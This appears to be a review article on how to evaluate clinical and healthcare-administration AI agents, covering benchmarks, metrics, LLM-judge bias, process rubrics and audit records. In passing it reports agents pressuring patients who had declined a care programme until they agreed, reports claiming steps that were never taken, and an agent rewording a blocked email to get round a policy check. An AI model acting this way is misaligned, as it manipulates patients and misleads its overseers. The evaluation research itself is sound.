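Accuracy counts every error the same. Suppose two agents each handle 100 potassium orders and get 90 right. The first wrongly orders 20 millimoles for ten patients with healthy kidneys who needed 40, so their potassium stays low a little longer. The second wrongly orders 40 millimoles for ten patients who needed 20 and whose kidneys can't clear the excess. Both agents are 90% accurate, but the second is much more dangerous.

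*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rates each decision for harm from 0 (no foreseeable harm) to 3 (a credible risk of death or permanent injury), and calls a decision potentially unsafe if it scores 2 or more. It rates clinical validity separately, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable). The two ratings can differ, since an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment may still carry a real risk.

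Reporting the number of errors at each harm level is safer than combining the ratings into one weighted score, because each hospital can then apply its own weights. A combined score depends on the weights chosen. For example, a system with 25 mild errors scores better than one with five severe errors only if a severe error counts for more than five mild ones, and no experiment can determine how many mild errors a severe one should equal.

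### Accuracy, macro-F1 and repeated runs

Accuracy, the share of runs with a correct decision, depends mostly on the most common kinds of case. Only 27 of the 750 cases in CliniCARE-Bench are medically ambiguous, so an agent that never gives the verdict "medically ambiguous" loses at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Macro-F1 gives every verdict equal weight. For a single verdict, precision (P) is the share of the agent's uses of that verdict that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of the cases deserving it that the agent identified. F1 combines the two:

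F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. An agent with an F1 of 0.8 on three verdicts and 0 on the fourth has a macro-F1 of 0.6, however rare the fourth verdict is.

Language models can give different answers to the same case, so evaluators often run each case several times. With k runs per case, pass@k is the share of cases the system gets right at least once, and pass^k is the share it gets right every time. The example below has ten cases with three runs each.

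| | Cases right 3 times | Cases right twice | Cases never right | Accuracy | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System B | 1 | 9 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 10% |

Both systems are right in 21 of 30 runs, so their accuracy is the same, but System B has a lower pass^3 because it is unreliable for almost every patient. However, System B's errors are easier to fix. If a hospital ran each system three times per case and took the majority answer, System B would be right in all ten cases, while System A would still be wrong in three.

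Real systems seem to be closer to System A. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on a subset of 148 cases, with extra indeterminate cases included. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.8% accuracy and was right all three times on 63.5% of cases. If its runs had been independent, with a 71.8% chance of being right on each case, that figure would have been only about 37%. It gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 13.5% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 20.9%. Rerunning a case won't expose these errors. All five systems had their lowest pass^3 on one of the two indeterminate verdicts.

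### Accuracy on CliniCARE-Bench

For the main results, Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems once on each of the 750 cases. Ten ran in their makers' own harnesses. The other six were open-weight models, whose makers publish the model files, and they shared one harness. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 76.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 75.6%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached 73.6%, and Qwen 3.7 Plus came last with 65.3%. The scores date from August 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

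Macro-F1 ranged from 0.555 to 0.701 and was lower than accuracy for every system, because the systems did worst on the two indeterminate verdicts. Opus 5 had the highest macro-F1 (0.701), followed by GPT-5.5 (0.699), the reverse of their order by accuracy. Their accuracy differed by four cases out of 750. To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, Chatrath and colleagues recommend a paired test, which uses only the cases where one system was right and the other wrong. On the 148-case subset, none of the 120 pairs of systems differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

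The ranking also changes from scenario to scenario. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first in at least one of the 25 scenarios. When every pair of systems was compared in each scenario, 30.2% of comparisons reversed the overall order and another 12.7% were ties. Much of this could be chance, because each scenario has only 30 cases, which gives a score of 75% a margin of error of about 15 points either way. But some differences are far too large to be chance. Accuracy in judging whether a diabetic emergency had resolved ranged from 23% to 90%.

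A hospital that wants an agent for one kind of audit therefore can't rely on the overall ranking, and 30 cases are too few to choose between systems with similar scores. It would need to test the leading candidates on more cases of that kind of audit.

The choice of harness mattered less here than in the earlier calculator study. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 62.8% and 66.9% in three harnesses, a difference that chance could explain. All three harnesses gave the model the same clinical tools, whereas the calculators in the earlier study added a new ability.

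### Scoring the state left behind

A single verdict is a poor summary of administrative work, which produces forms, letters and changes of status. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026) scores all three. Its 75 tasks are divided equally among three jobs: requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and managing a patient's care as a nurse, which includes contacting the patient and writing a care plan. The agent works in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications, with 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents. It can't go back after it submits a step or passes the case on.

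A language model drafted the case for each task from the handbook's rules. An annotator then worked through it in the simulator, and the resulting records became the reference. At least one practising healthcare worker and five of the paper's authors reviewed each one.

After a run, the scoring software examines the saved records, documents, event log and conversations. A program checks fixed requirements, and an LLM judge applies a written rubric. The run passes only if it satisfies both.

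Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did best of the 30 combinations of harness and model, passing 28.0% of runs. With 75 tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 37%. Its pass^3 was 18.7%, which means it completed 14 of the 75 tasks on all three attempts. It completed another 15 once or twice. The gap between the two rates varied widely across the three jobs. On insurers' reviews, it passed 41.3% of runs and completed 40.0% of tasks every time, but on care management the figures were 24.0% and 4.0%. An average over all the tasks would not show that the system is fairly consistent at insurers' reviews but erratic at care management.

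The paper also reports a rate of 3.8% from a separate test, unrelated to repetition, in which two systems had to handle all 25 tasks of one job in a single session. The systems opened many cases at once and finished few of them.

The conversations were an important part of the evidence. In 337 of the 5,886 failed runs, a patient declined a care programme and the agent kept rephrasing and widening the offer until the patient said yes. The final record would show only that the patient had consented.

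### Scoring each step on the evidence available at the time

A clinical agent can likewise reach the right diagnosis after days of bad decisions. In a study published in November 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens across 300 cases: 192 cardiology admissions, half from a Chinese teaching hospital and half from MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

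The team replayed each case as a series of checkpoints. In the hospital cases, each checkpoint falls after a day's new results arrive and before the doctors act on them. At each checkpoint, the system receives the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions, but never the doctors' opinions or plans. It then proposes a diagnosis, tests, treatment and a next step such as discharge. At the last checkpoint, it gives a final diagnosis.

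An LLM judge scored every decision for validity and harm. It had access to the patient's documented final diagnosis, which helps it spot missed dangers but can cause hindsight bias. It was therefore instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available at that checkpoint, to accept defensible alternatives, and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. Each decision received the lowest validity score and the highest harm score given to any of its parts, including important omissions.

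The published rates depend on human scores. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently rated every decision in 300 of the 1,289 runs, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The table shows how many runs with an acceptable final diagnosis contained at least one bad decision.

| Source of cases | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one clinically unacceptable decision |
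|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

These rates pool systems of very different quality. MIMIC-IV's terms of use did not allow its records to be sent to outside model services, so the team could test only open models that it ran itself on that dataset, and most of those are small or old. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the hospital cases is the better guide to how a current leading model performs. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

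The most common failure that physicians identified in the hospital cases was omitting something urgent (42.0% of failures), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%). The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last checkpoint before discharge.

"Potentially unsafe" refers to what could have happened if someone had followed the system's advice, and no patient was exposed to it. The study gives no matching rate for the doctors who treated these patients, so it can't show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care. In 40.5% of the hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis, the system made a potentially unsafe decision within the first two checkpoints, counting the one at admission, so the extra chances for error in longer stays don't explain the result.

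A further comparison shows why the checkpoints have to hide later evidence. When the systems received the complete record at every checkpoint, the share of acceptable final diagnoses was almost the same as with step-by-step evidence (77.8% against 77.4%). But the share of runs with an unacceptable decision along the way rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, according to the LLM judge. In about half of the intermediate decisions, the systems relied on results that did not exist yet. Giving an agent the whole chart and asking what to do on the first day is therefore a poor test of how it would behave on a ward.

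### What happens after someone corrects the agent

Chen, Jiang and colleagues then tested whether feedback could help a run recover from an error. They stopped each run at its first serious error and restarted it from the same point with different kinds of feedback. Some runs got no feedback, and others got only a message that the decision was not accepted and the system should reconsider. A third group got a structured correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Human annotators rated 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

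| Feedback | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone helped very little. The same correction in ordinary prose worked about as well as the structured version (72.6%), so the benefit came from its clinical content. But only 39.6% of the runs with a structured correction recovered to a defensible decision and stayed free of new unsafe problems for two checkpoints.

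It is less clear why corrections lead to more new problems. The team suggests that systems keep following a correction after new results have made it outdated. Consistent with this, claims that went beyond the current evidence made up 21.0% of the new problems after a structured correction, compared with 13.0% after a rejection. This difference explains only part of the increase. A language model drafted the corrections, and annotators judged 72.0% of them clinically valid, so an experienced doctor's corrections might do better. The annotators also confirmed a real error in only 84 of the 150 cases, although the differences between the kinds of feedback were similar in those 84. Because a correction can lead to new problems later, evaluators should keep scoring for several steps after it.

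### Checking the LLM judges

Much of this scoring depends on LLM judges, because clinicians can't read every run. In the first submission of the MIRA study, at least five judges built on GPT-4o produced the main scores, and the agent used the same family of models. The referee warned that a judge may prefer answers that resemble its own phrasing and reasoning. The draft reported a human check of the diagnosis judge, but none for the judges of medication, procedures or guideline adherence. The referee asked for clinicians to rescore 10% to 20% of those cases, or for a model from another company to repeat the judging. The objection concerns that draft and may not apply to the published version.

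The easiest check is to have the same judge grade the same outputs twice. Chatrath and colleagues had a judge assess twice whether each of 200 reports covered the required findings, and the two rounds agreed on 97.9% of 1,331 decisions. This agreement rules out much random noise, but the check can't detect bias, because a judge that always favours fluent writing will do so in both rounds.

Using judges from several companies can reveal some of that bias. In χ-Bench, the original judge and the top-scoring model were both Claude models. When GLM-5.2 judged the same runs, the leader's pass rate dropped from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, so the lead shrank from about seven points to about one. The size of the lead therefore depends on the judge, but this doesn't prove that the Claude judge was biased, because GLM-5.2 may have made more mistakes on those runs. Chen, Metelski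 and colleagues also had a healthcare worker check nine of the leader's runs. The worker agreed with the Claude judge on eight outcomes, but nine runs are too few to settle whether that judge was biased.

Panels can also expose badly written criteria. Five judges graded the process rubrics in CliniCARE-Bench and disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria. The most disputed criteria were those an independent expert review had already found too vague.

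Several models can agree with each other and still differ from clinicians, so humans need to rescore some decisions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that their judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, about twice the 23.5% that clinicians did. The judge and the clinicians agreed moderately on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (a kappa of 0.54) but poorly on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (0.21).

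Their sampling method corrects the rate for all the runs while people score only some of them. They sorted the runs into groups by the judge's labels, then drew a random sample from each group, taking extra runs from the groups the judge had flagged. Each sampled run counts as the number of runs it represents, so if clinicians score 20 of the 100 runs in a group, each counts as five. The corrected rate accounts for both the judge's false alarms and the dangers it missed.

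Human scores have limits too. The annotators agreed fairly well on final diagnoses but little on harm, where their agreement was 0.23 (1 is perfect). A harm rate therefore reflects the standards of a particular group of clinicians, and evaluators should publish those standards with it.

### GPT-5.5's three roles in CliniCARE-Bench

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy on CliniCARE-Bench. It also provided one of the three votes that set the reference verdicts and is the main judge of the outputs. Chatrath and colleagues examine this overlap but do not test it directly.

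GPT-5.5's role as judge can't have affected its accuracy score, because a program compares the verdicts. The choice of judge can affect the separate scores on evidence and process. The team used panels of judges for some of these scores, and found no sign that judges favoured models from their own family when checking citations of policy documents. GPT-5.5 alone graded whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether the report covers the required findings. OpenAI's systems had the highest scores for supported claims, but GPT-5.5 ranked fourth among the five OpenAI systems. This is mild evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't favour itself, though it doesn't rule out a preference for OpenAI's models in general. The team leaves a repeat with an independent judge for future work.

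GPT-5.5's vote on the labels is the bigger concern for accuracy. The team notes that the vote made no difference in the 556 cases where all three models agreed. But in the 183 cases with a two-to-one split, it decided the label whenever GPT-5.5 was on the winning side. Only the labelling version had the full criteria, but it is the same model as the tested version, so the two probably share some mistakes. If a shared mistake became the reference verdict, it would be scored as correct. Since GPT-5.5 leads by only four cases, a handful of such labels could account for its first place.

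Scoring only the 556 unanimous cases would not remove the problem, because GPT-5.5 agreed with the label in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same advantage because it also voted, and Claude Opus 5 may have some of it through its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The six open-weight models had no vote. The stronger check described earlier, with clinicians who see no model's report, would be fairer to all the systems.

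## Checking the evidence and steps behind a decision

An agent can make the right decision without checking the evidence for it. Suppose a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 28 needs 20 millimoles of potassium, the smallest dose on the menu. An agent that always picks the smallest dose will get her order right. Its log, which is scored separately, may also be complete. An evaluator will find the fault only by reading the trace and seeing that the agent never requested the kidney result.

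The trace records what an agent does but not why. An agent might open the kidney result, ignore it and pick the smallest dose anyway, and its trace would look the same as a careful agent's. Chatrath and colleagues do not try to score a model's private reasoning. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) accept the same limit for their method of auditing customer-service agents. The paired potassium cases described earlier can catch some of what the trace misses, because an agent that ignores the kidney result will order the same dose for both patients.

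### The process rubric

Clinicians wrote a process rubric for each scenario in CliniCARE-Bench, and the team applies it unchanged to all 30 patients. Each rubric lists four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited shortcuts. The shortcuts include inferring that something happened from a billing code alone, treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure, and claiming a cause that the record doesn't support. The clinicians weighted each item at one or two points.

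An LLM judge grades each item against the agent's final report and its trace. If the report describes a step, the judge gives credit only if the trace confirms it. The score is then

process score = max(0, (points earned for required actions − points lost for shortcuts) ÷ total points for required actions).

The rubric below is invented, but it follows the scenario on kidney injury after a CT scan.

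| Item | Weight | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Set the baseline creatinine from the right source | +2 | Done |
| Retrieve every creatinine value in the 48-hour window | +2 | Done |
| Confirm when the scan took place | +2 | Not done |
| Check for dialysis and end-stage kidney disease | +2 | Done |
| Cite the record behind each value | +1 | Done |
| Describe the injury as following the scan | +1 | Done |
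| *Shortcut:* treat the order time as the scan time | −2 | Committed |
| *Shortcut:* claim that the scan caused the injury | −2 | Avoided |

The agent earned 8 of the 10 positive points and lost 2 for taking a shortcut, so its score is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. If the scan took place 20 minutes after the order, the verdict may still be correct, but the same shortcut could produce a wrong verdict for a patient who waits ten hours. The example also shows that a rubric can count one mistake twice. The agent lost four points for confusing the two times because the rubric treats this as both a missed required action and a shortcut.

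The score can't go below zero. In the real rubrics, the required actions are worth 7 to 16 points in total, and in one scenario the penalties for shortcuts add up to more than that. The floor keeps one very bad run from cancelling out several good ones in a system's average, but it also means that a run that did nothing useful gets the same score as one that also took three shortcuts.

### Defect-free accuracy

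Defect-free accuracy is the share of runs in which the agent reached the correct verdict without taking a prohibited shortcut. The kidney-injury run above counts towards accuracy but not towards defect-free accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues compute both figures on the runs that produced a readable report, so the gap between them is the share of these runs with a correct verdict and at least one prohibited shortcut.

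All 16 systems lost ground, by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points. The table shows seven of them.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Gap in points | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 4.8 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 5.6 | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 8.3 | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 5.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 14.8 | 56.4% |
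| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 6.0 | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 10.3 | 65.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from seventh place to twelfth. About one in five of its correct verdicts involved a shortcut, compared with about one in 16 for GPT-5.5. On 750 cases, that is roughly 111 verdicts against 36, a difference far too large to be chance. Some smaller changes in rank are less certain. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol moves from 0.7 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.9 points ahead, but that lead is only about 14 cases.

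GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, at the bottom of the table, cost almost the same per run and have almost the same accuracy, but their process scores differ by ten points. GPT-5.4 mini typically made 42 tool calls per case and GPT-5.6 Luna made 18, so searching more did not mean investigating better. Changing the harness made little difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro's process score, which stayed between 66.6% and 66.9% in three harnesses. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 more computing effort raised its process score from 65.0% to 69.7%, but with 148 cases that increase could be due to chance.

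The grading method may widen the gap for systems with long traces. When a report and its trace together exceed about 500,000 characters, the judge grades them in pieces and counts a shortcut if it finds one in any piece, so a longer trace creates more chances for a false alarm.

Results from outside medicine follow the same pattern. Cao and colleagues rescored three models on simulated airline and retail tasks. A success counted only if the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one condition. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 originally beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61%, but under the stricter rule Mistral scored 16% and Kimi 27%. The conditions cover much more than the shortcuts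 in CliniCARE-Bench, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

### The suspected-peritonitis case

One CliniCARE-Bench case shows how much an agent's verdict and its investigation can differ in quality. A patient with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) came into hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by toxins building up when the liver fails. It almost always has a trigger. Chatrath and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that the agent had to establish whether the record contained a trigger and whether the staff had checked the other likely ones.

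The systems found real triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and arrived with abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. But the patient also had ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. When someone with cirrhosis and ascites becomes confused, doctors need to draw a sample of the fluid with a needle (paracentesis) to test for spontaneous bacterial peritonitis. This infection is the most dangerous trigger on the list. Nobody drew a sample during this admission, so the record doesn't show whether the patient had the infection, and the reference verdict is Lack of Data.

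Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, stating confidence of 78% to 100%. The rubric for this scenario has five required actions and four prohibited shortcuts. Only one of the four shortcuts was taken by any system, and it is shown in the last column of the table.

| Systems | Verdict | Required actions met | Ruled out peritonitis without a fluid sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen 3.7 Plus | Lack of Data (correct) | 0 | No |
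| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 3 | No |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 2 or 3 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax M3 | Yes | 1 to 3 | Yes |

The seven systems in the last row relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid in the abdomen. None of the 16 systems met the requirement to confirm that staff had evaluated the main possible triggers, most importantly by paracentesis.

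"Yes" answers half of the question, since the patient did have a trigger, so the reference verdict is debatable. But the other half matters for treatment, because restarting the missed medicine would not cure an infection. A reviewer who reads that the question is settled could also overlook the missing test.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to flag that nobody had worked up an important candidate. It then answered "No", so it gets no credit for accuracy. A clinician who read its whole report would still learn about the missing workup, which is arguably more useful than a correct label without supporting evidence.

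The three systems with the correct verdict took none of the required actions, so their process scores are zero. All three still count as successes under defect-free accuracy because they took no forbidden shortcuts. This is a weakness of the measure, which detects forbidden steps but not missing ones. The weakness is probably greatest when the right answer is Lack of Data, since an agent that barely opens the chart will also conclude that data are lacking. The three systems stated confidence of 0%, 50% and 95%, which doesn't help distinguish a sound conclusion from one based on too little searching. Evaluators should therefore report the process score next to defect-free accuracy.

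### Whether the evidence supports the report

The rubric covers the conduct of the investigation. Evaluators also need to check the individual statements in the report, which they can do only if each statement links to its source. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) recommends requiring these links for every claim. Evaluators can then score separately whether the agent found the evidence, whether it credited the right source, and whether it inferred more than the source supports.

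CliniCARE-Bench has four measures for evidence from the patient's record and four for policy documents. Each is a percentage, averaged over a system's runs.

| Measure | What it counts | Range across the 16 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Record-identifier precision | Cited record numbers that appear in evidence the agent retrieved | 98.5% to 100% |
| Claim precision | Clinical claims in the report that the cited evidence supports | 86.9% to 97.1% |
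| Retrieval coverage | Required record sources that the agent searched | 68.9% to 90.0% |
| Finding coverage | Required findings that the report addresses | 60.4% to 84.3% |
| Policy precision | Cited policy documents that govern the case | 76.4% to 89.9% |
| Policy recall | Governing policy documents that the report cites | 40.7% to 70.3% |
| Policy citation resolution | Policy citations that name a real document and a valid range of lines | 95.4% to 100% |
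| Policy citation support | Policy citations that lead to a real passage and whose passage supports the claim | 46.7% to 81.4% |

A report on kidney injury might include the claim that creatinine reached 1.3 at 40 hours after the scan, with a hospital admission cited as evidence. Record-identifier precision checks only whether the admission number appears in something the agent retrieved. Claim precision checks whether the cited evidence contains a creatinine value of 1.3 for this patient at that time. To measure claim precision, an LLM judge splits the report into single claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

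The coverage measures detect omissions. If the agent searches for dialysis orders and finds none, the search still counts towards retrieval coverage, because the verdict may depend on that empty result. But if the report never mentions that the patient isn't on dialysis, the agent loses finding-coverage credit. A search also counts only if it concerns the right patient. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) similarly withholds full credit when the agent attaches relevant evidence to the wrong patient or clinical context.

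Record-identifier precision was close to perfect for every system, so it is useful as a minimum standard but not for choosing between systems. Claim precision differed more and varied with the harness. It averaged 96.5% in Codex (OpenAI's harness), 92.2% in opencode (the shared harness for the open-weight models), 89.8% in Gemini CLI and 87.7% in Claude Code. Small and large models in the same company's harness had almost the same scores. Across the 16 systems, the rank correlation between claim precision and accuracy was −0.28. With so few systems, that is indistinguishable from no relationship.

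Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines whether a reader can trace a report to its evidence, while the model determines whether the verdict is correct. Their evidence about the harness is suggestive but incomplete. Three of the four harnesses ran only their own maker's models, so the differences between harnesses could equally come from how each company trains its models. The best evidence for the harness's role is that six unrelated open-weight models scored within three points of each other in opencode. Running one model in several harnesses and comparing claim precision would separate the two explanations. The team ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses, but reports only accuracy, process scores and resource use for that test.

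An agent can also score higher on claim precision by saying less. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest claim precision (97.1%) but covered only 76.8% of the required findings. Claude Opus 5 covered the most findings (84.3%), and 88.4% of its claims had support. In every harness, claims that the judge couldn't verify outnumbered contradicted claims by at least three to one, so agents went beyond the evidence more often than they misread it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest retrieval coverage and finding coverage of all 16 systems, even though its claim precision was 90.3%. Its low coverage fits its large number of shortcuts.

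### Citing the rules that apply

A verdict on whether staff followed protocol also depends on which protocol applies, so the policy measures compare the documents a report cites with those that govern the case. If four documents govern a case and the report cites two of them and nothing else, policy precision is 100% and policy recall is 50%.

In real reports, at least three-quarters of the documents that systems cited did govern the case, but no system cited more than 70.3% of those it should have. Missing a document matters when one sets a threshold and another contains the exceptions. Part of the shortfall comes from reports that cite no policy, since these score zero for recall and are excluded from the precision figure.

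Some policy citations named a missing document or an invalid range of lines. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 of these across its 750 runs, MiniMax M3 produced 159, and GPT-5.5 produced none. Even when the cited passage existed, it often did not support the claim. Average support ranged from 46.7% for two Gemini models to 81.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the team considers these figures conservative because the judges sometimes rejected nearly word-for-word citations.

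Citing policies well did not clearly lead to better verdicts. When the team removed the policy library and reran five systems on 148 cases, two became less accurate, two became more accurate and one stayed the same. None of the changes was statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss a modest effect. The models' training data may already have covered the common guidelines. It is unlikely to have included a hospital's own potassium protocol, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its agent would do equally well without access to local rules. Citations also help a reviewer check the verdict, even if they don't make it more accurate.

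### Do rubrics punish sound but unusual work?

Some developers advise against grading an agent's steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that checking for a set sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. It suggests that grading the result is often better than grading the steps. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better outcome. For complex coding tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly recommends judging whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

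Medical education offers some support for this objection. Examiners have long argued over whether to grade trainees with checklists or overall ratings. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, scores on a task checklist had a correlation of only 0.19 with ratings of overall performance, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item scale of broader competencies. The checklist was also unreliable, which would by itself weaken the correlation. A checklist did better in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound. The checklist and the overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. It used a five-point scale, whereas most such studies use yes-or-no items.

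The best way to allow for different valid routes to a decision is to prohibit bad inferences instead of prescribing steps. CliniCARE-Bench prohibits such inferences as "shortcuts", and these are the only part of its rubric that defect-free accuracy uses. An agent loses no credit for reading the radiology report first or last, or for calculating a threshold by an unexpected method. But a blood culture doesn't test abdominal fluid, so treating it as if it did is an error whatever route the agent takes.

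This reply doesn't apply to the required actions, so the process score is more exposed to the objection. An agent may establish a fact in a way the rubric doesn't cover and miss the points. Anthropic also advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, but agents in CliniCARE-Bench see only a short query and never the rubric. Leaving a check unstated is defensible for steps that any competent clinician would take without being asked, but less so for conventions of the benchmark. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* gives medical examiners advice that also applies here, which is that checklist items should be relevant, based on evidence, and able to separate good clinical performance from bad.

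Test environments can also allow for unusual steps. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) has agents act within recorded hospital episodes, where a sensible request may have no recorded result because the real staff never made that request. The environment labels such a request as valid exploration and doesn't automatically count it as an error. It flags an agent that cites evidence it could not have seen, which is an error whatever steps the agent took.

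Weights partly solve this problem. Clinicians can give a minor lapse one point and a serious one two, so an odd but harmless choice is penalized only lightly. But defect-free accuracy ignores the weights, so a one-point shortcut disqualifies a correct verdict just as a two-point shortcut does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in their own pass-or-fail rule and propose grading violations by risk. *READY or Not* (2026), which uses CliniCARE-Bench as its running example, defines success as a correct verdict with no *disqualifying* process defect. A hospital could easily adapt this definition by deciding in advance which shortcuts disqualify a run and reporting the rest separately.

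Rubrics also need correcting after use. When judges kept disagreeing about an item in CliniCARE-Bench, the team sent it back to experts for revision. Of two of the most disputed items, one didn't state the time window for narrowing antibiotic treatment, and the other covered heart-failure treatment, where standards had changed over the years. An agent could easily fail items like these while practising good medicine.

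People should also read some of the failures, because judges can agree with each other while applying a bad criterion. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that their judge had marked as successes with violations, and found that 4.8% to 6.2% of the flagged runs were false alarms, depending on the model. In some, the agent had only used different words from the policy, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". They also found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate alternatives. If CliniCARE-Bench had a similar rate of false alarms, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap would shrink by less than one point. But Chatrath and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and clinical shortcuts may be harder to judge than violations of airline rules.

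It would also help to compare error rates in runs with and without each prohibited shortcut, within the same scenario, to see whether the shortcuts predict wrong verdicts. The published gap doesn't show this because it counts only shortcuts in runs with correct verdicts. If agents are wrong more often when they treat the order time as the scan time, there is support for prohibiting that shortcut beyond the opinion of the clinicians who wrote the rule. If they aren't, the rule may still be worth keeping for rare but dangerous cases, but the clinicians should have to explain why.

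## Scoring whether the audit record is complete

A judge can't spot a shortcut in a step that the harness never logged, so every check of an agent's evidence and process depends on what the audit record preserves. Suppose the patient with a potassium of 3.1 and a filtration rate of 28 receives her 20 millimoles, and the next morning her potassium is dangerously high. To find out what happened, an auditor needs to reconstruct:

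- who or what acted, from the clinician who assigned the task down to the tool that placed the order
- which patient the action concerned
- which versions of the model, the harness and the hospital's protocol were in use
- what evidence the agent had read, with the values as they stood at that moment
- what the harness blocked, and what the agent then tried again
- who approved the order
- what changed in the patient's chart

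Blocked attempts are easy to leave out of the audit record because they don't change the chart. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around a rule. Likewise, an auditor would see an order for 20 millimoles differently if the log showed that the agent had first tried to order 40.

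### The software's log and the model's explanation

An agent can write, "I reviewed kidney function and reduced the dose," without ever opening the kidney function result. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's requests, may separately log that the agent requested the filtration rate at 09:14 and received the value 28.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, warn that a language model's explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, add that generated text can imply that a task is complete when nothing has changed in the record. Their system keeps such text as an explanation but never accepts it as evidence that the task is complete.

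Evaluators should therefore credit a field only if software outside the model wrote it. The explanation is still worth keeping because it can help a reviewer find the right log entry, and evaluators can check its claims against the cited evidence as described earlier.

### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach after something goes wrong and derive five conditions for reaching it. The table applies these conditions to the potassium order.

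| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures | How the potassium record could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of required fields recoverable for each | The log shows a search but not the value it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; amount of activity in the missing phases | The log omits a blocked first order |
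| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle | No field holds the filtration rate, so nobody can tell whether the approval rule applied |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable to the person who started them | The log names the ordering tool but not the clinician who assigned the task |
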